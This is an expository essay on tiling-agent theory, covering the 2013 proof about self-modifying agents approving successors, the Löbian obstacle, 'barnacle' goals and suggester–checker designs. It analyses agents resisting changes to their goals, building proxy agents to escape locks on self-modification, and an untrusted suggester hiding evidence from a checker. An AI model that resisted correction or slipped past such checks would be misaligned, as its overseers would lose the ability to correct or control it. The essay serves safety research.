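# Do tiling-agent results require agents with explicit utility functions?

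## Successor-building agents and what it means to have a utility function

Tiling-agent theory is a branch of mathematical AI safety research that studies agents that can build other agents or rewrite themselves. Its main problem is to find when such an agent will approve a successor, whether a new agent or a modified version of itself, that keeps its goals and its way of deciding. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did the founding research and refined it at two Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. The name comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced their draft paper. It describes agents that approve the construction of agents highly similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that a pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

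The agents in this theory are idealizations. Some act only on what they can prove. Others maximize expected utility. They use a utility function to assign each outcome a number, weight each number by the outcome's probability, and choose the act with the highest total. Most of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, and their makers do not usually write a goal into them as a separate part. How far the theory applies to such systems depends on what its results assume about goals, and "has a utility function" covers several assumptions that are easy to confuse.

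### The road and the self-modifying program

Someone who wants a road could lay it by hand, make a tool and steer it, or build a creature that also wants the road. The creature has an advantage over the tool because it can deal with a swamp or a rockfall that the builder never thought of. "Wants" here means that the creature picks its acts by whether they get the road built, regardless of whether it has feelings. A creature that wants to lay as many stones as possible might put them anywhere, so a builder who cares about the road has no reason to choose that design.

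In the theory, self-modification is the same choice as building a successor, even though only one agent seems to be present. A program that rewrites its own code at noon decides which program will run at one minute past. Like the road-builder, it can judge the options by whether what the later program will do serves its present goal. This judgment doesn't depend on whether the later program counts as the same individual. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes the related point that a software agent that can switch bodies or duplicate itself may have little practical need to preserve any particular copy, and that for some purposes it may be better to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories.

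The two cases also overlap in practice. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, pointed out that a system designed to be averse to changing its own source code might instead build proxy agents to carry out the modified computations. A theory of self-modification that left out the building of other agents would not cover this route.

The builder cannot work out every action of its successor in advance. If it could, it would gain little from the successor's greater skill. It has to approve the successor based on general knowledge of how the successor decides, and assumptions about the form of goals enter at this step.

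### Tiling, the Löbian obstacle and goal-content integrity

A property *tiles* if an agent that has it is not motivated to build successors without it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is about the conditions under which agents maintain their properties over time. The property may be a goal or a method of reasoning, and one can tile where the other does not. For example, an agent that wants to build a road might replace a slow planning method with a faster one but keep its goal. Harmful goals can tile as well as benign ones, but tiling matters for safety because a good property that tiles would last through later rewrites that no human checks. According to Demski and colleagues, earlier researchers studied agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, whereas the paper's own results are for agents that maximize expected utility.

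The *Löbian obstacle* is the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff met when they set up a proof-using agent in the most straightforward way. In this setup, a parent agent and its successor both act only on proofs in the same proof system. The parent can establish that the successor will act only if it has first proved that the act serves the goal. To approve the successor, the parent must infer from the existence of that proof that the act does serve the goal. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules out that inference as a general principle for a consistent system that reasons about its own proofs, so the parent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself on these grounds.

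Bostrom uses the term *goal-content integrity* for the claim that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, whatever those goals are, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He restricts the argument to final goals, since any competent agent will revise its subgoals as it learns. A road-builder, for example, can give up a bridge for a tunnel. Stephen Omohundro had already made the underlying argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008), where he argued that almost all self-improving systems would come to protect their utility functions from modification. His later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Both Bostrom and Omohundro allow exceptions.

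An agent could have every reason to pass on its goal and still be unable to establish, by its own standard of evidence, that a given successor would act on it. Goal-content integrity is an informal argument about a very wide range of agents, and its premises are stated loosely enough that they might or might not fit a learned network. The tiling results are theorems about exactly specified agents, so their premises are easier to identify, but they apply to far fewer agents.

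### What "having a goal" can mean

Omohundro's ten-minute talk shows how easily the meaning of "having a utility function" shifts. He first calls a system intelligent if it attempts to accomplish some goal through the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether its designers used neural nets or theorem provers. A little later he allows that builders may at first leave the goals "buried, encoded in an algorithm". Then he appeals to a theorem of economics by which an agent must behave *as if* it maximized expected utility, or else be open to exploitation. Finally he says that it is critical to represent the utility function explicitly. He links these stages by arguing that a system able to reason about its own future would have reason to make its goals clear to itself. He is predicting what such systems would do, but a buried goal is still different from a represented one, and a result proved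 for one need not hold for the other.

"Having a utility function" can mean four things, which need separate names. For each, it helps to ask whether the agent consults the goal when it decides, whether the agent can reason about the goal, and whether an outsider can read the goal by inspecting the agent.

| Sense | What it is | Does the agent consult it? | Can the agent read it? | Can an outsider read it? |
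|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored utility function | A scoring rule over outcomes that is a separate part of the agent | Yes, when it decides | Only if it can inspect that part | Yes, if the format is legible |
| Goal sentence | A statement G, true or false of an outcome, that the agent tries to make true | Yes, through its criterion of action | Yes, since it reasons about G | Yes, in the agent's code or axioms |
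| As-if utility function | A scoring rule that an observer can use to describe the agent's choices | Not necessarily | Only by studying its own choices | By inference from choices, not by inspection |
| Distributed values | Tendencies spread over a network's weights and triggered by context | No separate part exists to consult; the tendencies operate in the decision itself | Not directly | In part, by experiment |

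An agent with a *stored utility function* U computes, for each available act *a*, the sum over all outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*), and takes the act with the largest sum. It can use U this way without being able to read it, because a program can call a scoring routine without representing that routine among the things it reasons about. If the agent can forecast what a successor will bring about, it can likewise score the forecast with U without reading U. But it must be able to read U to write the same goal into a successor, or to argue that a successor will choose well *because* it scores outcomes the same way.

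A *goal sentence* G is part of a *criterion of action*, the condition that must hold before the agent acts. In the 2013 setting, the criterion is roughly that the agent has proved that the act achieves G. An observer can always turn G into a utility function by assigning 1 to outcomes where G is true and 0 to the others, but an agent that maximizes the expected value of this function can act differently from one that requires a proof. Suppose G is "the road exists", and the only promising act has a 60 per cent chance of producing the road, while doing nothing has no chance. The agent that maximizes expected value scores the act at 0.6 and takes it, while the agent that requires a proof does nothing. The two senses of having a utility function are therefore different, and the Löbian obstacle arises from the criterion of action, which the observer's utility function leaves out.

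An *as-if utility function* is part of an observer's description of an agent's choices. When those choices are consistent enough, coherence theorems guarantee that some utility function and some set of probabilities fit them. No utility function fits inconsistent choices. Omohundro gives the standard example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, so that Memphis would have to score higher than itself. Even when an agent is consistent, the observer may be unable to identify a single function. Someone who carries an umbrella may mind rain a little and think it likely, or mind it a lot and think it unlikely, and an observer who sees only the umbrella cannot tell which. A good fit also does not reveal how the agent makes its choices. An agent that stored a utility function and calculated perfectly would have that same function in its as-if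 description, but so might an agent that worked entirely by habit.

*Distributed values* are the hardest to test for, because a network has them only if no part of it stores a utility function and its tendencies to favour some things over others are spread through the machinery that produces each decision. A network might use a scoring rule somewhere in its weights that nobody has located, and that would still be a stored utility function. In shard theory, a hypothesis about how training forms values, these tendencies are separate learned influences, or shards, each active in contexts like those that reinforced it. A network may also produce statements about its own values, but these are outputs of the same training and can be wrong.

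### The senses applied to cases

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heater on when its sensor reads lower and off when it reads higher. The setting is a separate part that the device uses and anyone can read from the dial. But it is neither a stored utility function nor a goal sentence in the sense above, because the rule concerns the present reading and not the outcome of an act. If an electrician wired the thermostat to a heater in another building, it would go on switching by the same rule. An observer can easily give it an as-if utility function, since it behaves as if it scored room temperatures near 20 highest. If someone puts a candle under the sensor, however, the heater stays off and the room goes cold. The observer then has to say that the function scores the sensor's temperature instead of the room's, although nothing in the thermostat has changed. As-if utility functions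 are easy to find for simple devices, and it would be odd to expect a thermostat to defend its setting just because one fits it.

A chess engine comes much closer to the textbook agent. It searches through moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches with a separate evaluation function, and plays the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's best defence. An outsider can read this function easily if it is a list of values for pieces and positions, but much less easily if it is a small neural network, as in many current engines. The engine cannot inspect the function, because its search covers only chess positions and not its own code.

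The robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* has a utility function that depends on how much chess it plays in the world, and it can foresee that changing this function would affect how much it plays. An ordinary chess engine has a scoring rule but cannot foresee the effects of changing it, so it does not resist when an engineer replaces its evaluation function. Storing a utility function is therefore not enough for goal-content integrity. The function has to cover outcomes that a change of goal would affect, and the agent has to be able to predict the effect.

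People also build successors, but they fit the scheme badly. A person can write down a goal, such as "finish the road by autumn", and consult it, but most of what motivates that person is not on any such list. Bostrom remarks that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may often be because they do not know precisely what those goals are. He also mentions people who decide to have a child even though they expect their final values to change as a result. They may not particularly value the child yet, but they expect to come to value it for its own sake. Bostrom offers explanations that would save the general thesis that agents protect their final goals, such as that these people already have a final value about what kind of person to become. Whether or not one accepts these explanations, people know their own values only partly, and the argument for protecting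 goals has to allow for that.

In the road example, the builder presumably cares about many things besides the road, and would be horrified if the creature built it through a neighbour's house. A creature that wants only the road has one of the builder's goals without the concerns that normally constrain it. The example assumes that a builder can take a goal out of one agent and install it in another. That is possible with a stored utility function or goal sentence, but when an agent's values are distributed, it is far from clear that anyone, including the agent, could extract a goal in this way.

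Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play a video game. A training program adjusts the network to raise the reward it earns, which here is the game score. The explicit scoring rule is in the training program, not in the network. In the simplest design, the finished policy takes in the screen and outputs a move without computing a score or comparing outcomes. (Some designs use a learned estimate of future reward to choose moves, which makes them more like the chess engine.) While the game resembles the training games, "it maximizes the score" may be an excellent as-if description of the policy. But if the prize was at the right-hand end of every training level and a tester moves it to the left, the network may still run right, because training left it with tendencies that matched the score only when the prize was on the right. An engineer can copy the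 policy perfectly by copying all its weights, but the weights offer no obvious place to start if the engineer wants to copy only its goal into a network of another design.

A language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running code or sending messages, combines two of the senses. Suppose its operator writes, "Book the cheapest flight that arrives before noon." Like a goal sentence, this instruction is true or false of an outcome. The operator can read it, the agent can quote it and reason about it, and the text is an input to every choice. The agent also has trained tendencies that the instruction doesn't mention, perhaps to ask before it spends money and to refuse to use a stolen card. Unlike the 2013 agents, it has no criterion of action, because nothing in the program blocks an act until the agent has shown that the act satisfies the instruction. How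 much weight the agent gives the instruction, and how it resolves the ambiguities, depends on its trained tendencies, which can't be read as the instruction can.

If this agent hands its task to a successor, it can pass on the instruction word for word, but how the successor treats the instruction depends on the successor's own training. Two agents with the same instruction but different weights might book the same flight on most days and behave quite differently when the only cheap ticket requires a false declaration. The successor can therefore share the goal sentence without sharing the distributed values, and a tiling result that concerns only the sentence would not settle how the successor acts.

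### The question in exact form

A tiling result could "require" an explicit utility function in two senses. The first is that its proof assumes one, as in a theorem that begins "let the agent maximize the expected value of U". Such a proof doesn't apply to agents without a utility function, but the conclusion may still be true of them for another reason. The second, stronger sense is that agents without a utility function cannot tile, or have no reason to protect their goals. That claim would need a separate argument.

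Two questions apply to the 2013 tiling proof, the Löbian obstacle, the 2025 theorems and the thesis of goal-content integrity. The first is which of these each result needs: a stored utility function, a goal sentence in a criterion of action, an as-if utility function, or only distributed values. The second is whether the agent must be able to read the goal, in itself and in its successor, or only act on it.

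## The goal in the 2013 tiling proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present their proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which MIRI released as a draft in 2013. They begin with the easiest possible world for a reasoning agent, one that is deterministic, free from outside interference and known to the agent. The agent describes this world in first-order logic, a formal language with exact rules for what counts as a proof. Its only preference is its goal, a sentence G in the same language.

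### How a parent approves a successor

The paper calls the parent A1 and the successor A0, counting down towards the last agent in the line. Both follow the same criterion, which allows an act only if the agent has proved it *safe*. An act is safe if it leads either to G or to the default, the harmless outcome that results when the agent does nothing. Requiring proof that the act leads to G would be too strict for an agent that builds other agents. A1 cannot prove that A0 will reach G, because A0 may search for a suitable act and find none.

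Building A0 is itself an act, so A1 needs a proof that building A0 is safe. The argument runs as follows.

1. A1 inspects A0's design and proves that, for every act *b* open to A0, A0 does *b* only if A0 has proved that *b* is safe.
2. A1 infers that, for every such act, A0 does *b* only if *b* really is safe.
3. A1 proves that if A0 does nothing, the default results.
4. A1 concludes that the outcome will be G or the default whatever A0 does, so building A0 is safe.

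If □₀[φ] means "A0's proof system proves φ", then step 1 gives "A0 does *b* → □₀[*b* is safe]", and step 2 gives the same statement without the □₀, "A0 does *b* → *b* is safe".

Step 1 concerns how A0 works. A1 might examine the part of A0 that drives its motors and establish that this part moves only when it receives a valid proof. Because step 1 is stated "for every act," A1 can reason about all of A0's possible acts at once, without simulating A0 or knowing which act it will choose. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the requirement to reason in this general way the Vingean principle.

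The Löbian obstacle arises in step 2, because A1 has to treat A0's proofs as true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid it by changing the proof systems so that A1 can rely on A0's proofs in a limited way. G remains the same kind of goal after these changes.

The conclusion in step 4 only permits building A0. An A0 that never acted would pass the same test, since its inaction would leave the default in place. The criterion also doesn't rank G above the default, so to achieve anything, the agent needs some other part that searches for acts that lead to G. The proof thus shows that the parent passes on to its successor a restraint defined in terms of G, which is weaker than a drive to bring G about.

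### The two registers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the set-up with two registers, storage cells that hold whole numbers *x* and *y*. The payoff is $20 if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, $0 if the registers are left untouched, and −$1000 otherwise. Here G is the sentence "*x* + *y* = 8 and *x* × *y* = 12", and leaving the registers untouched is the default.

Suppose A1 has not solved the problem and is considering whether to build A0, which searches faster. A1 inspects A0 and finds that A0 writes to the registers only when it has a proof that the numbers satisfy G. If A1 can trust those proofs, it knows that the payoff will be $20 or $0 and never −$1000, even though it doesn't know the answer.

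A0 first tries 4 and 4, which add up to 8 but multiply to 16, and then 3 and 5, which multiply to 15. It then tries 2 and 6, proves in two lines of arithmetic that they meet both conditions, and writes them. If A0 had run out of time after its second attempt, it would have written nothing and the payoff would have been $0, but A1's approval would still have been correct.

These agents do not use the dollar amounts as a utility function. Consider an agent that cannot multiply and has to guess among the nine ordered pairs of non-negative whole numbers that add up to 8. Two of the nine are right (2 and 6, in either order). A guess is worth (2 × $20 − 7 × $1000) / 9, or about −$773, so an agent that maximizes expected value leaves the registers alone. If the penalty were $1 instead of $1000, a guess would be worth about $3.67, and the maximizer would guess. The agent that requires a proof does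 nothing in both cases. It uses the payoffs only to sort outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, regardless of how bad the unacceptable ones are.

### What the proof assumes about G

Hibbard drew the same distinction in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He described agents that choose actions to maximize a sum of future utility, then noted that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents "are not utility-maximizers" but have a goal stated in predicate calculus (first-order logic). His remark is about how these agents choose, since an observer could still describe what they want with a utility function.

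Hibbard contrasts them with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design, which also relies on proof. One part of the machine deals with the environment while another searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it would yield more utility than keeping the current one. Utility is defined as the total reward the machine can expect up to some final time. Hibbard therefore counts the Gödel machine as a utility maximizer that requires proof where others calculate. Whether an agent that acts only on proofs has a utility function depends on what the proofs are about, and in the 2013 paper they are about a sentence.

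A goal sentence is simpler than a utility function because it is either satisfied or not, with nothing in between. The proof still requires A1 to be able to state G, because G is part of what A1 must prove about A0. A1 must also be able to read A0's goal sentence and relate it to its own. If A0's *x* stood for the number on a display instead of the number in the register, A0 could prove its version of G, act on it, and leave the wrong number in the register. In the simple setting, A1 can check what *x* stands for by inspection, because both agents describe the same fully known environment in the same language.

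The problem becomes harder once the agents have sensors and A0 learns facts that A1 did not have. Later in the paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff need a way for A1 to express that whatever A0 comes to believe about the environment is true. A1 has to distinguish the thing in the world, its own symbol for that thing, and A0's symbol for it. They do this with set theory, a much stronger system than the first examples need. The set theory is there to make a sentence refer to the same state of affairs for both agents, which presupposes that there is such a sentence.

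The proof also requires every act of A0's to pass a check that A1 can find in A0's design. It isn't enough that A0 has always behaved as if it wanted G. If A0 could also act through a reflex that bypassed the proof-checker, step 1 would fail, however sensible the reflex. A company that trained a network to fill registers might watch it write 2 and 6 a million times and still have no substitute for step 1, because nothing in the network makes its acts depend on a proof.

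The parent needs G because its own criterion mentions G, but the successor needs it only when the parent cannot work out what the successor will do. Suppose A1 has already solved the problem and builds a one-line program that writes 2 and 6. The program has no goal, yet A1 can prove directly that running it makes G true, so the criterion allows it. This wouldn't be tiling, since the program lacks the criterion and could not apply it to a successor of its own. But it shows that an agent of this type can in principle build things without goals. A goal sentence in the successor is a way for the parent to predict what it will do, and the need for one grows with the gap between what the successor can do and what the parent can foresee.

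This proof needs a goal sentence in a criterion of action, and the parent must be able to read that sentence in itself and in its successor. It does not need a stored utility function. Distributed values alone would not be enough, because neither step 1 nor step 2 can be written down for an agent that has only those. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, Yudkowsky described the pattern that reproduces itself as including "the goal or utility function", but the logical part of the paper uses only a goal.

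### Barnacles

The proof doesn't guarantee that the successor has the same goal as its parent. Suppose the parent, A1, has the goal G, and its successor, A0, has the goal "G and B", where B is a condition that isn't part of A1's goal. Whenever A0 proves that an act leads to "G and B", the act also leads to G. All four steps of the proof still hold, so A1 approves A0. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the extra condition a barnacle.

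Barnacles can only add conditions to the goal. A1 would reject a successor with the goal "G or B", because that successor might bring about B and leave G false. But A0 can approve a successor with the goal "G and B and C" by the same reasoning A1 used to approve A0, and later agents can keep adding conditions. Every later goal implies G, so each agent meets A1's standard, though the last one may have a goal very different from A1's.

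In the register problem, B might be "the smaller number is in the first register". This rules out one of the two solutions and does no harm. If B is "the first register holds 5", no act can satisfy the whole goal, because 5 and 3 multiply to 15. Provided its axioms are true, the successor will never find a proof, so it will never change the registers. A1 approves it anyway, since $0 is acceptable. Or B might be "every other register in the machine holds 0". A successor with that goal would write 2 and 6 and erase everything else in memory, and A1 would have no reason to reject it, because G does not mention the rest of the memory.

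The last case matters most for safety. A parent of this kind protects exactly what its goal sentence states. Its human designers may want many other things, but the parent will let a successor override any that are not in G. The abstract that MIRI published with the draft refers to "similarity of the offspring's goals" and does not claim that the goals are identical. The property that tiles in the proof is acting only on proofs that an act leads to G or the default. The exact goal is not part of that property.

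An agent that compared successors might do better. If B made G harder to reach, an agent that wanted the highest probability of G would have a reason to prefer the successor without B. The 2013 criterion instead tests each successor separately for whether it is safe to build, and the successors with and without B both pass.

### Why hard-wiring the goal is not enough

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reject the idea that an engineer could keep an agent's goal fixed by storing G in memory that the agent cannot overwrite and letting the agent rewrite everything else. This would be more direct than proof, but they argue that a goal affects what an agent does only through the other parts of the agent that read it.

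In the register problem, suppose the sentence "*x* + *y* = 8 and *x* × *y* = 12" sits in locked memory. The agent can rewrite the routine that interprets "×" so that the sentence is true of 3 and 5. It can change the table that links *x* and *y* to physical registers. It can replace the part that chooses actions with a faster one that never reads the locked memory. Each change leaves the sentence intact but may lead the agent to do the wrong thing. To prevent this, the engineer would have to lock the interpreter, the table and the part that chooses actions, along with anything else that can affect how they work.

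A participant in the discussion below *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* proposed a design that goes some way towards this. The agent's thinking and decision algorithms were fixed, with the top-level goal part of the decision algorithm, and only a database of beliefs could change. The same participant saw that this design is flawed because the goal makes sense only in the context of certain beliefs, and those can change. For example, an agent told to protect a town's drinking water could keep that instruction but stop protecting the reservoir because it had come to believe that the reservoir was a swimming pool.

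The agent can also get around the lock without changing any part of itself, by building another machine that does not share its restrictions, like Omohundro's proxy agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's naturalistic principle is meant to deal with cases like this. It requires an agent to treat itself as a part of the world, so that the same rule governs rewriting its own code, laying a brick and building a robot.

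Without the principle, the approval problem would be much easier. An agent could follow two rules: its outward acts must achieve G, and its changes to itself must leave it following both rules. It would never have to infer from a later self's proofs that G will come true. But this requires a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment, and ordinary events move things across that boundary. For example, attaching a new processor makes an object in the environment part of the agent.

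The same weakness affects a language-model agent whose instructions are in a file it cannot edit. Locking the file protects only the text, so further training could still change how the agent interprets and follows the instructions.

### An untrusted suggester and a trusted checker

One of the paper's designs leaves room for a learned network. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff divide an agent into a suggester, which proposes acts along with proofs that they are safe, and a checker, which allows an act only after verifying its proof. The parent has to trust the checker and its connection to the motors, but not the suggester.

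The division is possible because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the register problem, the suggester might be a large neural network that nobody understands. However often it proposes 3 and 5, it cannot supply a valid proof that they multiply to 12, so the checker never lets the act through. When it proposes 2 and 6, the checker confirms the arithmetic and the agent writes the numbers. It makes no difference whether the network has the goal of solving the problem or learned strange habits in training. A successor could also use a completely different network as its suggester, and the parent would only need to inspect the checker again.

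An agent of this kind would have distributed values in its suggester network and a goal sentence, G, in its checker. Only G would tile, but the network would still have considerable influence. It determines which safe acts to propose, if any, and its tendencies select the solution when G allows more than one. When the agent builds a successor, the network can propose one with a barnacle, and the checker will pass it as long as the successor's goal implies G. The network's trained tendencies can affect anything G doesn't cover, so a designer who relied on the checker would need G to cover everything important.

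The checker's protection also depends on logic being monotonic, which means that adding premises never takes away a conclusion. If certain axioms imply that writing 2 and 6 makes G true, they still imply it whatever else the agent learns, such as the contents of the other registers. A suggester therefore cannot get a bad act approved by hiding information from the checker. It can still withhold a good proof, in which case the agent does nothing and the default outcome follows.

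A probabilistic conclusion, by contrast, can be correct given what the checker knows and wrong given one more fact. Suppose the checker approves any act with an expected payoff of at least $20, and the suggester proposes a bet on a fair coin that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The checker correctly calculates an expected payoff of $30 and approves. But the suggester has already seen the coin land tails and hasn't told the checker, so the bet is certain to pay $10, which is below the threshold. A suggester could cause this without malice, for example if it were a network that training had made more likely to report encouraging evidence.

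In their rough extension to expected utility, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff preserve the parent's trust by requiring the successor to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts, which few real agents could do. In the discussion of the 2013 post, one participant said the failure had improved understanding, because researchers could now say precisely why the split breaks down for agents that maximize expected utility. Nate Soares kept the split in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (MIRI, 2014), a technical report on agents that have a suggester and a verifier and whose observations are random. He showed that such an agent can tile if it is confident enough that the causal structure of its environment has a suitable form. This extra premise concerns the environment, and the verifier still checks proposals against an explicit standard.

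### How far the model is from a real agent

Yudkowsky wrote in the 2013 post that the paper's content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He explained that first-order logic has convenient tools for reasoning about proofs but is a poor way to represent most environments outside a computer chip. He compared the paper to a description of how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power. He said that such a description is far from a working chess program, but that someone who cannot give it is confused about chess. He added that nobody can be certain the analogy holds for self-modifying AI.

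Yudkowsky started with proof because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, an agent that rewrites itself a billion times should expect about a thousand corruptions. Testing cannot easily bring the chance per rewrite low enough. But if the axioms are true, the conclusions of a chain of proofs are also true, however long the chain grows. He thought proof was particularly suited to changes in an AI's own code, because they happen inside a chip, where events are close to deterministic.

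In the discussion, a defender of the paper suggested that the eventual solution might not use theorems but could still have "logic-like properties". Some participants doubted that logic was the only way to get such a guarantee. One noted that the total risk stays below 2 per cent if the chance of failure is 1 per cent at the first step and falls tenfold at each later one. Another asked in response what would make it fall. Another proposed statistical processes in which a step away from failure has to balance any step towards it. None of these proposals included a replacement for G in an agent without a goal sentence.

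Hibbard raised a different doubt, about whether proof gives an agent certainty. An agent can prove statements of pure mathematics without assuming anything about its surroundings, but if its goal concerns the environment, its proofs depend on assumptions about which observations are likely and whether its own memory is reliable. He concluded that such proofs are no more dependable than statistical calculations that rest on the same assumptions. He also pointed out that recent successes in AI came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. His argument doesn't affect the 2013 theorem, which assumes that the agent fully knows its environment, but it weakens the case for expecting real agents to have a proof-based criterion of action.

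One participant in the discussion came close to the question of learned values. They expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-like abilities, to consist of many interacting specialized modules, "rather than a mathematically defined utility function". They thought such a system could have dangerous values, and that its values could drift, but that the measures to prevent this seemed completely different from anything the paper's line of research might produce. The lack of a utility function does not distinguish such a system from the agents in the logical part of the paper, which have none either. But a system of interacting modules might also lack a sentence that all its modules serve and a checkpoint that all its acts pass, and without those A1's reasoning cannot get beyond step 1.

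## The Löbian obstacle and the kinds of reasoner that meet it

In step 2 of the 2013 proof, A1 treats A0's proofs as true. A1 uses the same proof system as A0 and acts on its own proofs, but it cannot take this step within that system because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability.

### Löb's theorem

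Let S be a consistent formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so S can express claims about what it proves. The notation □φ means "S proves φ". The soundness schema for S consists of the claim □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Löb's theorem states that if S proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then S also proves φ. So if S cannot prove a sentence, it also cannot prove that its proofs of that sentence would be reliable.

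Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists the conditions that the derivation needs:

- Necessitation: if S proves A, then S proves □A.
- Distribution: S proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- Positive introspection: S proves □A → □□A, which means that whatever S proves, S provably proves.
- Self-reference: for any φ there is a sentence ψ that S proves equivalent to "if S proves ψ, then φ".

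Now suppose that S proves □φ → φ. Then S also proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by self-reference.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by necessitation from one half of line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by distribution.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distribution again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by positive introspection.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. ψ, from lines 7 and 1.
9. □ψ, by necessitation from line 8.
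10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Let φ be "3 × 5 = 12". Then ψ amounts to "if S proves this sentence, 3 × 5 = 12". If S could prove that its proofs of "3 × 5 = 12" were reliable, the ten lines would turn that into a proof that 3 × 5 = 12. S also proves that 3 × 5 = 15, so it would be inconsistent. Because "3 × 5 = 12" is false, saying that S's proofs of it are reliable amounts to saying that S has no such proofs, and hence that S is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, is therefore a special case of Löb's.

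### Why each generation gets weaker

In the register problem, A1 and A0 both reason in a system T. For every act *b* open to A0, A1 needs to prove that if T proves *b* safe, then *b* is safe. It can prove this for writing 2 and 6, but only by first solving the problem it wanted A0 to solve. For writing 3 and 5, A1 can prove that the act is unsafe, but it can't prove that A0 will never find a proof that the act is safe, for example by proving that 15 equals 12. T would be inconsistent if it proved the act both safe and unsafe, so to rule out such a proof A1 would have to prove that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

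Giving the parent a stronger system removes the difficulty for one generation. Let T⁺ be T with the soundness schema for T added as new axioms. A parent that reasons in T⁺ can treat every proof in T as true, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T. The successor doesn't have the schema for T, so it can approve only agents that reason in something weaker still. Later agents might be faster, but each could prove less than the one before. Each rewrite uses up one such schema, so an agent that rewrites itself a billion times would need to start with a billion of them.

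### The goal plays no part in the derivation

The ten-line derivation works for any φ, whether it is a claim about a road, registers or the digits of π. MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, explains the problem using the example of an AI that acts only if it can prove that the act leads to a "good" outcome. Fallenstein's explanation doesn't require a definition of "good".

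An agent can meet the obstacle without having a goal. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine that may perform some act once it has verified some sentence A. Suppose the machine may open a valve once it has verified that the pressure is below a limit. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, but it still can't open the valve, because it has learned only that A is provable. It has to check every line of the proof itself, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

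Weaver shows that the same problem arises when the machine reasons about itself. It may have a short proof that A is provable, while the proof of A is astronomically long. A designer can handle both cases by letting a proof that A is provable license whatever a proof of A would license, but this rule doesn't cover everything. For example, the machine may prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. The rule then doesn't license the act, even though a proof of either half would.

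So the obstacle depends on the criterion of action requiring proof. If A1's criterion required a proof that an act's expected utility is at least $20, A1 would have to show that what A0 proves about expected utility is true, and Löb's theorem would block that too. Giving the agent a stored utility function or taking one away would not remove the obstacle.

### Three principles that conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the Löbian obstacle to three individually reasonable requirements: the Vingean principle, the naturalistic principle, and tiling, which here means that the parent can approve a successor that uses the same proof system.

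A theory that gives up any one of these conditions avoids the obstacle. Without the Vingean principle, the theory can let the parent foresee each of the successor's acts and check it directly, so the parent never has to rely on the successor's proofs. If the successor may be weaker than its parent, the stack of schemas works until it runs out. Without the naturalistic principle, the designer can add a separate rule that copies of the agent are allowed, which removes the need for a proof but brings back the sharp boundary between agent and environment.

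Weaver describes a milder separate rule that lets the second agent think but not act. The second agent then becomes a theorem-proving assistant, and changing the first agent's licence is enough to deal with it. For a machine that rewrites itself, the rule could limit which parts of its source code it may change.

### Two repairs and their defects

One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repairs replaces the stack of schemas with an *infinitely descending* sequence of theories. Each theory contains the soundness schema for the next, and each is at least as strong as a fixed base such as Peano arithmetic. This simple version is inconsistent. In a working version, the theory numbered *n* asserts the next theory's soundness only on the condition that *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Each agent can check this condition for its own number, which gives it the trust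 it needs, but no agent can prove the condition for all numbers. The sequence is then consistent if set theory is. However, the theories cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers, so an agent in this sequence is formally permitted to trust its successor but lacks a true account of why that trust is justified.

The other repair, *parametric polymorphism*, is named after a way of writing programs that work for many types of data. Every agent uses the same theory, which has an extra symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. The theory includes the rule that if κ is above zero, then whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. A parent can therefore accept what its successor proves about κ as true of κ − 1, and no agent has to move to a weaker theory. But each generation subtracts another one, so if κ is any actual number, the trust runs out after that many generations. A parent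 whose goal concerns the whole future therefore can't show that its line of successors will serve that goal.

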